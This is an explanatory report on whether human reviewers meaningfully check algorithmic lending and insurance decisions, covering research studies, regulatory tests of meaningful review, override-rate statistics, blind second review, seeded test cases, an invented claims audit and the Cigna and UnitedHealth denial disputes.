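*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested whether loan evaluators correct an accurate algorithm's mistakes better when they can see the main factors behind its recommendations. Lu described the results in an interview, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. Together with the algorithm, they wrongly refused fewer people without approving significantly more bad loans. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The interview gives no figures, so a bank can't use it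 to estimate the size of the benefit.

Human involvement may also have benefits beyond accuracy. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report less gender bias at an Asian microloan company when evaluators had both machine explanations and a large amount of information. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving a banker at a European savings bank the final say over AI investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

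There seems to be much less evidence about people who review a language model's work in lending or insurance. The Chinese lender comes close, because its system sometimes uses language models and gives the officer a written report. But Chen and colleagues do not separate the language models' effect from that of the rest of the system.

Reviewing a written report could be harder than reviewing a score. A draft credit proposal might report that turnover grew steadily but omit the largest customer's bankruptcy, and an approver who reads only the draft cannot know what is missing. A bank could test this cheaply by planting the same omissions in two sets of files. One group of underwriters would get the draft and the other only the accounts, and the bank would compare how many omissions each group finds.

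### Why refusals are hard to study

A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count its wrongful refusals directly. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can leave the lender knowing almost nothing about a reviewer's ability.

Suppose an underwriter reviews 1,000 applications. She approves 600, of which 60 default, and refuses 400. Her accuracy depends on what those 400 would have done:

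| If the 400 refused applicants… | Share of good applicants she approved | Share of bad applicants she approved |
|---|---|---|
| would all have repaid | 57% | 100% |
| would all have defaulted | 100% | 13% |

The lender's records are consistent with both the first row, in which she is much worse than a lottery, and the second, in which she is excellent.

The most direct solution is to lend to some of the refused applicants. If the bank picks 40 of the 400 at random and 12 default, it can estimate that about 120 of the 400 would have defaulted. That means the underwriter approved about 66% of the good applicants and 33% of the bad ones, though with only 40 test loans the figure for bad applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 45%. At the earlier lender's £800 profit on a good loan and £5,000 loss on a bad one, the test would cost about £37,600. It could also push some borrowers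 into debt they can't repay, so the bank should use small loans and leave out anyone who clearly couldn't afford one.

Comparing strict and lenient reviewers who get their files at random is cheaper. Suppose the stricter underwriter approves 600 of 1,000 applications and has 60 defaults, while a colleague approves 700 of another 1,000 and has 84. If the colleague approves everyone the stricter underwriter would, her additional 100 loans produced 24 defaults. That 24% rate is well above the lender's break-even rate of 13.8%, so the stricter underwriter was right to refuse those loans. The comparison provides no information about the 300 people both would refuse. A lender can also check whether refused applicants later repaid a loan from somebody else, but they may have got different terms or improved their finances first.

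The studies above handle this problem differently. Gaudeul and colleagues knew how every borrower had behaved because all the borrowers played the game before anyone chose between them. Costello and colleagues mainly studied changes in the size of credit limits, so most borrowers still had a payment record. Jansen and colleagues could compare two sets of loans fairly because the applications had been divided at random, but they couldn't tell which refused applicants would have repaid. Chen and colleagues used only approved loans, so their results leave out any good borrowers the officers turned away.

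Insurers have a similar problem with claims. A wrongly rejected claim looks like any other rejected claim unless the customer appeals or someone investigates it again.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human reviewers may do harm if the reviewers often fail to improve decisions. He writes about public bodies, but most of his argument also applies to banks and insurers.

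Green's first premise is that people can't do what oversight rules require. They are supposed to notice a system's errors and correct its biases, but the evidence suggests that they usually do neither reliably. The Joint Research Centre's results support him, and EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised them, concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The lending studies partly counter his premise, since Costello's lenders improved on their model when they had information it lacked. But this only shows that some reviewers can do the job, and a rule that merely requires "human oversight" doesn't ensure that a firm has such reviewers.

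His next premise is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. A regulator that would reject a discriminatory scoring model may accept it once a person signs each decision, and the firm can then avoid asking whether it should use the model at all. How far this is true depends on the rule. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, meaningful review takes a decision outside the ban on solely automated decisions, so a firm gains a lot by claiming that its reviewers are effective. The AI Act gives firms less reason to make that claim, because a system can remain high-risk whether or not someone reviews its output.

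Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who chose and built the system to the person who failed to catch its mistake. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an extreme case from 2018, in which a self-driving car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. An underwriter with 90 seconds per file has more time, but not enough to be fairly held responsible for everything in the file. Defenders of oversight can reply that the law can also hold managers responsible, as the FCA does when it expects senior managers to answer for AI systems, but this protects the underwriter only if investigators ask who set her workload.

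Green concludes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public should be able to review that evidence before the system goes live. The Parliament Magazine's article similarly calls for mandatory tests of human oversight.

*Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing discrimination. A widow whose insurer disputes her life insurance claim may want to explain herself to someone who understands grief, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to give her someone to talk to, but it doesn't show that the person will notice when the software is wrong.

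Green's argument is strongest against counting reviewers as a safeguard without testing them. It is a weaker reason to remove reviewers, because that leaves the flawed model in place. A firm could address most of his concerns by first deciding whether the model is good enough to use without review, then adding reviewers where it has evidence that they help.

### Designing the reviewer's task

What a firm shows its reviewers, what it allows them to do and how it treats them can all affect how well they work. The evidence is much better for some of these choices than for others.

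A reviewer can judge the case before or after she sees the recommendation. If the screen shows "6%, approve" before she opens the file, she may look for reasons to agree. Recording her own view first would prevent this and show whether the system changed her mind. But she might then defend her first answer against good advice, and she would have to read every file in full. Neither Costello's experiment nor the Joint Research Centre's compared the two orders, and Costello's slider started at the machine's recommended limit. A bank could hide the recommendation in a random tenth of referrals and see whether decisions differ.

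The evidence is better on whether to show reasons. Wang, Zhang and Lu found that seeing the factors behind a recommendation helped evaluators spot inconsistencies between them. For example, a model might count a borrower's high income in his favour and his low earnings against him. But reasons alone may not be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how the AI graded each characteristic, but still didn't earn more. In Lu and Zhang's study, evaluators improved decisions only when they had both explanations and a large volume of information.

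Evidence from medicine also suggests that context matters. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information did. A lender should therefore show reviewers the model's main reasons next to the documents they came from, and draw attention to anything the model didn't use, such as the explanation and tax returns of the electrician whose income dipped after he broke his wrist.

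Reviewers also need authority to act on what they find. Before they got the slider, some of Costello's lenders had to follow the recommended limit, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Loosening those controls improved payments. But the car lender's underwriters had enough freedom to favour risky loans that helped them win bids. It seems sensible to let a reviewer override freely when she records new evidence or a factual error, and to require a colleague's approval when she has only a different opinion. Personal connections reduced the value that the Chinese loan officers added, and assigning cases at random would prevent officers from choosing friends' applications.

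Training should include practice on cases with known answers, because the outcome of a real loan isn't known for months or years. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed professionals who said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right, and who asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank could mix old files in which the documents reveal a mistake by the model with files in which the model was right. If every file contained a mistake, trainees might learn to overrule the model every time.

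New reviewers can probably learn from past cases and also with AI. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that AI could help medical novices learn to diagnose lung cancer without making their errors more alike. This matters when a case needs two approvers, because they are more likely to catch each other's errors if they don't make the same ones.

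Better software can make it harder to keep reviewers alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, found that those with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, especially if they were experienced. It concludes that people and AI may do best together when the AI is less accurate. Few banks would choose a worse credit model to keep their underwriters alert, but they could send them fewer routine approvals and more cases that need a decision.

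Rewards affect which mistakes reviewers make. The Chinese loan officers added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. In July 2024 the company began explicitly including the default rate on each officer's loans in evaluations. Afterwards, soft information added more value and most of the incentive problems did less damage, although pressure from colleagues' results did not ease. Fatigue and complex applications did more damage, perhaps because careful decisions take more effort.

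If a bank judges an underwriter only on defaults, she can lower her default rate by refusing all doubtful applicants, and the bank won't know which of them would have repaid. Her evaluation should therefore also include how well she documents her decisions and how a colleague rates a sample of her refusals.

Firms also need to protect reviewers who disagree with the system, though there is little direct evidence on how to do it. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the employer wants fast approvals, such a reviewer may approve a loan she doubts. A firm can make disagreement safer by not ranking staff on how often they agree with the software, and by letting them send a disputed case to someone outside the sales team. If one reviewer overrides the system far more often than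 others, her manager should check whether she gets the hardest files before criticising her.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

None of this helps if reviewers don't have time to read the evidence. A reviewer with 250 cases in a seven-hour day has about 100 seconds for each. If opening the file takes 20 seconds and recording the decision takes 30, that leaves about 50 seconds for the evidence. She might confirm that a payslip matches the income on the form, but she couldn't read two years of tax returns.

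Averages can mislead because cases differ. The reviewer could clear 200 simple cases in a minute each and spend 4.4 minutes on each of the other 50. This would be reasonable if the 200 needed only a quick check, such as whether a document is legible. But then those cases may not need a referral, and cheaper staff or software could do the check.

To work out staffing, a firm should time several experienced reviewers on a sample of real cases, with the original documents. It can then calculate:

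reviewers = (cases per day × minutes per case) ÷ (minutes in the day × share of time spent on cases × share of days worked)

Suppose reviewers spend 80% of a seven-hour day on cases, with the rest going to breaks, messages and training, and are at work on 85% of working days. For 250 cases a day, the firm needs:

| Minutes per case | Cases per reviewer on a day at work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
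| 1.7 | 198 | 2 |
| 5 | 67 | 5 |
| 12 | 28 | 11 |
| 30 | 11 | 27 |

The last row matches the length of the Chinese lender's interviews. Even the first row requires two people, because one person handling all 250 cases would have only about 80 seconds for each after breaks and other work.

A firm that can't afford 11 reviewers should usually refer fewer cases before it cuts the time spent on each. With two reviewers and 12 minutes per case, it could review about 47 cases a day and choose the ones where review helps most. If a careful review gains £148, as for the applicants with a 10% risk in the previous section, and a hurried one gains £10, then 47 careful reviews would gain £6,956, while hurried reviews of all 250 cases would gain £2,500. But the firm can't drop cases that the law requires a person to review. For those, it has to hire more people or take fewer applications.

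Staffing for the average day also leaves little room for busy ones. Eleven reviewers at 12 minutes per case can handle about 262 cases a day. If 350 arrive one Monday, 88 are left over. With room for only 12 extra cases a day, the team would need more than seven working days to catch up. Deciding in advance which cases can wait and training people from other teams to help would be better than telling everyone to speed up, which would encourage rubber-stamping.

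Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value during the busiest hours and in the half-hour before dinner. The effect was small, but it is easy to avoid. A manager can schedule the longest files for quieter hours and stop assigning new files just before a meal.

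## Testing whether the review is real

A firm can give its reviewers time, authority and the right documents and still not know whether they assess the cases or just approve what the software proposes, because the log shows a name next to a decision either way.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The assessment also notes that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data report making automated decisions, partly because many call their systems "decision support". That label is accurate only if the people using the systems really make the decisions.

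US regulators heard something similar in August 2026 from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers. According to the draft minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, but he has seen little documentation. He said a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. A firm that can't find one probably has no real review, but one good example out of 10,000 cases is weak evidence about the rest.

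### What three official tests accept as proof

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
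5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer's authority and influence overlap, but she can have authority without influence. For instance, her job description may let her overturn a refusal while her manager reverses every override she makes.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. In the draft's example of a failure, a bank's software uses a customer's spending and repayment history to decide whether to offer her a higher credit limit, and no one looks at the case unless she challenges the result.

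The draft's example of a review that passes is less convincing. In it, an HR manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and decides to warn an employee about lateness. The example doesn't mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late or checked that the clock was right. A manager who signed fifty such warnings in ten minutes could have the same paperwork. The draft tells firms to keep a record of how the person was involved, but doesn't specify what the record should contain.

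California's privacy rules define human involvement by three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse that output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The second requirement is the most demanding. An underwriter who studies a credit score for an hour but never opens the applicant's payslips would probably fail it. The rules don't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

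The third test is in the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, the US insurance commissioners' questionnaire for examiners. An earlier NAIC draft asked insurers to discuss whether there was "a human in the loop", how they found errors and whether they had cut staff when they introduced the system. Version 7.0 goes further. Legal 500 reports that it asks examiners to consider:

- whether the reviewer really has the power to overturn a decision, change it or pass it to someone more senior, and whether the records show that reviewers use that power;
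- whether she has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the tool performs;
- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that it works through measures such as override and escalation rates.

Examiners would also ask for documents that back up what managers tell them. Several commenters wanted a formal framework for judging that evidence, but the working group chose to rely on its existing examination handbooks.

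It is unclear whether version 7.0 is final. The commissioners met in Dallas from 14 to 17 November (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026), but Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still described adoption as planned. Insurers should treat the text as a draft until the NAIC confirms a vote, but they should still prepare for it. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* predicts that the Supplement will become the standard framework for regulators' questions about AI, even outside the twelve states that piloted it.

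| Test | Evidence that would probably satisfy it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ICO draft | A record for each decision of what a trained reviewer with authority considered before it took effect | She reads every file but misses most of the errors |
| California's definition | Evidence that a reviewer with the right knowledge and authority analysed the output and the other relevant information | The same |
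| Supplement, version 7.0 | Documented overrides, reviewers' qualifications, and override and escalation rates | The rates look healthy, but many of the overrides are mistakes |

A conscientious underwriter who never catches an error could pass the first two tests, though the third would at least raise the question of whether her work achieves anything. But an insurer whose handlers check half the files very well might impress a US examiner and still fail the ICO's test for the other half. A firm therefore needs evidence about individual cases as well as evidence that the process catches errors.

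Checking the reviewer's credentials is not enough to show that the review is real. NCOIL (2025), a draft model law from a body of US state legislators who work on insurance, defines a "qualified human professional" as someone with legal authority to adjust or deny the particular claim. A licensed handler who confirms 300 refusals in one morning would meet that definition.

### Why the override rate misleads

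The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate, so managers and examiners will be tempted to rely on it.

Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors without overturning any correct outputs. Their override rate is 1.6%. Another system errs in 20% of cases. Its reviewers catch 20% of the errors, which is 4% of all cases, and wrongly override 5% of the correct outputs, which is another 4%. Their override rate is 8%.

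The second team's review is worse, even though the team looks more independent. In 1,000 cases, the first team reduces its system's errors from 20 to 4. The second team corrects 40 of its system's 200 errors but adds 40 new ones, so the total stays at 200.

In the previous section's symbols (*e* for the system's error rate, *h* for the share of errors corrected and *w* for the share of correct outputs overturned):

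override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Very different reviews can therefore produce the same rate:

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 7.7% |

The reviewers in the last row override at random and nearly double the number of errors.

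The override rate is more useful once a firm knows how often its system is wrong. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers correct is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If reviewers override 0.5% of recommendations and the system errs in 6% of cases, they correct at most about 8% of the errors. The same override rate would be no cause for concern if the system erred in 0.6% of cases.

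The override rate can also miss useful work. Suppose a reviewer asks for a missing payslip, the software recalculates and changes its recommendation, and she agrees with the new one. The log shows no override, although her request changed the outcome. The firm should compare the final decision with the recommendation as it stood when the case reached her. It also shouldn't set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by overturning decisions in trivial disputes.

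### Time, variation and reasons

A firm can run three checks on records it may already have.

One test is how long reviewers spend on each case. If the firm timed careful readings when it planned its staffing, it can count how many live decisions took much less time. This count is more useful than the average, which a few long cases can raise. The firm should also check which documents the reviewer opened, because a file left open over lunch looks like an hour of careful review. A fast decision may be fine if the claim is an obvious duplicate, but confirming a refusal without opening the customer's evidence is much harder to defend.

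If the firm assigns cases at random, differences in override rates can show whether reviewers work differently. Suppose the team overrides 6% of recommendations and each reviewer has 400 cases. If they all worked in the same way, about 95% of them would have override rates between 3.7% and 8.3%. A reviewer at 1% and another at 14% must be working differently, though the figures don't show which of them is right. Similar rates don't prove that reviewers are doing good work either, since reviewers who approve every recommendation will all have an override rate of zero.

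The firm should also read the reasons that reviewers write. "Refused in line with policy terms" would fit almost any refusal, while "the plumber's report dates the leak to March, before the policy began" could only come from one file. To test whether the reasons are specific, a manager can give a colleague ten files and ten reasons with the names removed and ask her to match them. Guessing would produce one correct match on average.

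Good reasons are weaker evidence of a real review if software drafts them, because a language model can mention the plumber's report whether or not the reviewer has read it. The firm should then look for facts she found herself that were missing from the system's summary.

### Blind second review

None of those checks establishes whether the decisions were right. For that, somebody has to decide a sample of cases again without knowing what happened the first time:

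1. The firm draws a random sample of completed reviews, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software. A sample of overrides and complaints would leave out the errors that nobody noticed.
2. It removes the score, the recommendation, the first reviewer's decision and her notes.
3. A second reviewer gets the original documents, makes her own decision and writes down why.
4. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person settles the case without knowing who decided what.
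5. The firm compares the settled answers with the software's recommendations and the first reviewer's decisions. This provides estimates of *e*, *h* and *w*.

The second reviewer must not see the first decision, because she may assume that a colleague has already done the work. The firm should also send some cases to two second reviewers, to measure how often careful people disagree when they work separately. If they disagree on 10% of files, it would be unfair to treat every disagreement with the first reviewer as the first reviewer's mistake.

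For loans, the method can test only whether the evidence justified the decision, and second reviewers may share the first reviewer's wrong beliefs about who is a good risk.

The ICO rejects spot checks as a substitute for reviewing each decision. Blind second review is consistent with that position because someone has already reviewed every case, and the sample tests how well they did it.

The main drawback is the number of second reviews it takes. If the system errs in about 6% of cases, 240 second reviews are enough to estimate that rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. But the sample will contain only about 14 errors, too few to estimate reliably what share the reviewers catch. Finding 62 real errors would take more than 1,000 second reviews.

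### Seeded cases

A firm can get enough errors by planting them. A seeded case is a case with a known error that the firm places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Collect real errors from blind second reviews and successful appeals, and plant similar ones in similar proportions. Otherwise, the firm may test reviewers on mistakes that its system never makes.
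2. Adapt old files by changing the names and other identifying details, then add one error that a careful reader could find in the documents. Two experienced colleagues should try to find it first, to make sure the test is fair.
3. Make a clean twin of each file, in which the software's recommendation is right. These measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.
4. Add a few of the files to the ordinary queue each day and assign them at random. The firm has to block any payment, letter or credit record that the decision would normally trigger.
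5. Record the decisions and later show the reviewers what they caught and missed.

To estimate a catch rate near *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the firm needs about this many seeded cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 62 cases (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 246.

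Those 62 cases measure the team as a whole. If six reviewers split them, each gets about ten, and the margin of error for one person is about 25 percentage points. A manager shouldn't discipline a reviewer for missing four out of ten, but may have reason to test her further.

Staff may resent secret tests and waste time wondering which customers are real. The firm should tell them that it puts test cases in the review queue, and why, without saying which cases are tests.

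### Lessons from airport baggage screening

Airports have used this method for years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button to report a threat, the machine displays a notice that the image was a test. If she lets the bag through, it shows her what she missed. Most screeners never see a real bomb at work, so without these tests the airport would have little idea how many they would catch. The projected images also give screeners practice.

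Claims teams have a similar problem, since serious errors can be rare and nobody labels them, but the method is harder to use on claims. A screener judges an image in a few seconds and can be tested many times in a shift, while a claim takes minutes to read and may contain a dozen documents that have to agree with each other. A gun is also suspicious in any image, whereas a handler may only notice an error in a claim by comparing the invoice date with the policy date.

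Seeding can also change the performance it measures. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeded cases make the errors reviewers are looking for more common. A firm that seeds heavily for a month may therefore overestimate the share of errors its reviewers usually catch. It would do better to add a few cases all year.

Reviewers may also learn to spot the seeds. Screeners may remember pictures they have seen before, or notice that a projected knife has unnaturally sharp edges. In a claims queue, the clues might be a customer with no phone record, a claim number out of sequence or an error that is always a wrong date. A handler who notices the pattern may tell the others. The catch rate then rises while real customers get the same careless review as before.

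The firm can test whether seeded files are recognizable by giving people outside the team a mix of real and seeded files and asking them to pick out the seeded ones. If they do better than chance without reading the evidence, the seeded files need revising. The firm can also compare catch rates on new and reused seeded files, and retire any that many reviewers have seen.

The most important comparison is between the catch rate for seeded errors and the results of blind second review. If reviewers catch 85% of the seeded errors but only 5 of the 25 real errors in the second-review sample, either they recognise the seeded errors or those errors are too easy to spot. The firm should then trust the result from the real cases.

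### An audit of a claims team

In this invented example, an insurer's software pays straightforward home insurance claims and proposes refusing others. Each proposed refusal goes to one of five handlers, chosen at random, before the customer gets a letter. The claims manager tells an auditor that a person decides every refusal. As proof, he offers a written policy and an override rate of 3%.

Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) advises insurers to be ready with evidence of how their controls work in practice. The auditor asks for these records from the past quarter:

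- every original recommendation and final decision, with the times and the handler's name
- the documents each handler opened
- the handlers' written reasons
- their training records, authority limits, targets and any warnings about performance
- appeals and their results

The policy and training records are good. Handlers see each case before the refusal takes effect, have all passed a course on the software, and can overturn a refusal of up to £5,000 without asking anyone.

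The workload is less reassuring. The software proposed 12,000 refusals over 60 working days, or 40 a day for each handler. The handlers have two hours a day to review them, which is three minutes per file. Experienced staff from another office need about eight minutes per file when the auditor times them.

She then arranges a blind second review of 240 of the quarter's cases. Over the next six weeks, she adds 62 seeded cases and their 62 clean twins to the queue, where they make up about 2% of the files. In each seeded case, the software recommends refusing a valid claim.

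The 3% override rate turns out to be an average of five very different figures: 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.2% and 12%. With 2,400 cases each, chance would rarely take a handler outside the range from 2.3% to 3.7%. One handler, Priya, made 288 of the team's 360 overrides, so the auditor separates her results from the others':

| Measure | The other four handlers | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0.75% | 12% |
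| Median time per case | 48 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Files in which the handler opened the customer's documents | 28% | 96% |
| Reasons that mention a fact from the file | 7 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Seeded errors caught | 3 of 50 | 9 of 12 |
| Clean twins wrongly overturned | 0 of 50 | 1 of 12 |

In the blind second review, the software's recommendation was wrong in 24 of the 240 cases. The original handlers had corrected five of those errors but missed the other 19, so 19 customers who should have been paid were refused. The handlers had also overturned two correct refusals. If the sample is typical, the insurer wrongly refused about 950 people in the quarter (plausible range about 550 to 1,350), but only 120 customers had won an appeal.

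The four handlers agreed with the software in 47 of the 50 seeded cases where it was wrong. The manager is right that they should have agreed with it most of the time, because it was right in 90% of cases, but that doesn't explain why they missed these errors. Badly designed seeds don't explain it either, because the blind second review found that the team had also missed most of the real errors.

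The auditor concludes that the four handlers are rubber-stamping. Their reviews meet the ICO's draft criteria on timing, authority and training but fail on attention to the relevant data, because in most files the handlers never opened the customer's documents. Their refusals therefore probably count as solely automated decisions, and the insurer owed those customers the legal safeguards for such decisions. California's definition doesn't apply to insurance decisions, but it would lead to the same conclusion.

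An examiner using version 7.0 might have accepted the 3% rate if she had seen only the average. But the questions about whether the process is well designed and works in practice should have led her to the three-minute files.

Priya's review is real, though imperfect. Twelve seeded cases are too few to measure her catch rate precisely, but the gap between her and her colleagues is very unlikely to be due to chance. She finds five minutes for each file by working through lunch and staying late, and her manager has warned her twice for being slow. The auditor recommends withdrawing the warnings and scrapping the daily target, because it penalises the only person who is really reviewing the files.

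The insurer also has to reopen the refusals that nobody properly reviewed, starting with the largest losses. In 15 of the 24 wrong recommendations, the software had missed optional accidental damage cover listed on the second page of the policy schedule. Correcting that fault would remove more than half of the errors before a handler opened a file. Even then, reading 200 proposed refusals a day at eight minutes each would take almost 27 staff hours, and the team has ten hours available.

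## Mass denials in health insurance

The claims handlers in the invented audit had three minutes for each proposed refusal. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds, according to internal company records that reporters saw. A lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth, a rival insurer, used software with a 90% error rate to cut short nursing care. Both figures are widely repeated, but no court has tested either at a trial.

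US health insurers generally pay only for treatment they consider medically necessary. For expensive treatment they often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree before the patient gets it. For routine treatment, the doctor usually bills the insurer afterwards. Many states require a company doctor to review the case before an insurer refuses to cover either kind of treatment on medical grounds.

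### How Cigna refused claims in batches

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks bills for about 50 cheap tests and treatments, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels. The first three steps below come from Cigna's own description. The fourth comes from *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, a summary of the company's account in the trade publication Becker's.

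1. The patient's doctor sends a bill with a code for the test and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether Cigna's policy accepts that test for that diagnosis. For vitamin D tests, the policy accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director (a doctor whom the insurer employs to review claims), in a group of up to 50.

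The dispute is about what the medical director then does. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that directors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds. Internal records showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

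The conclusion that nobody read most of these files would hold even if the 1.2-second figure were inexact. The records attribute 121,000 refusals in January and February 2022 to one director. Over 40 working days of seven hours, she would have had about eight seconds for each, even if she did nothing else.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients whose claims she refused. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because his bones hurt, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would probably have required a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The matching software used only the codes, but a doctor who opened the file could have read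 about his bone pain and the test result.

Cigna had a financial reason to work this way. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims unchecked because reviewing them cost more than paying. Other former executives put the cost of processing a refusal at up to a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review of each claim could easily have used up that saving. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

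### Cigna's reply

Cigna called ProPublica's report biased and full of errors. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused test, and they can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna adds that the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans.

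These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months. But paying 94% of claims correctly wouldn't show that the other 6% should have been refused.

Cigna's argument about harm is stronger, because an unpaid bill for a vitamin D test is usually less serious than a refused operation, and many doctors could fix a wrong code in minutes. Its reply is less convincing on whether anyone reviewed the claims. Cigna says its medical directors do review mismatched claims, and it told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say they could reject claims without examining them. It declined to answer further questions, so it is still unclear how one doctor could have examined 121,000 claims in two months.

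Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence, and it repeated the point about algorithms in its formal answer to a lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). PxDx does seem to be a simple lookup table rather than machine learning, but a fixed procedure for sorting claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

Cigna compares PxDx to the process that Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, uses to reject wrongly coded bills. ProPublica replies that Medicare's process does not reject claims on medical grounds. Software can reliably detect a missing code, but whether a patient needed a vitamin D test is a medical question.

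### What a court has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging among other things that a computer had decided their claims even though Cigna had promised that a medical director would. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patients themselves said doctors used the system to deny the claims.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument. It held that Cigna doesn't keep its promise of a decision by a medical director if an algorithm decides and the director merely "pushes the button". The judge ruled on what the promise means, but did not find that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button, because at that stage he had to assume that the patients' account was true.

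The court also ruled partly for Cigna. Three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had never handled their claims, and they offered nothing to contradict it. Patients often can't tell which process produced a refusal, and the insurer holds the records that would show it. The court also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified the terms of their plans that covered the treatment, and one had also sued too late.

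The plaintiffs' lawyers are now receiving those records. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the schedule proposed in August, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

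### UnitedHealth and the length of nursing care

The PxDx denials were for care that patients had already received. The allegation against UnitedHealth is more serious because it concerns people who still needed care. They were covered by Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

The tool is nH Predict, developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need after leaving hospital, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

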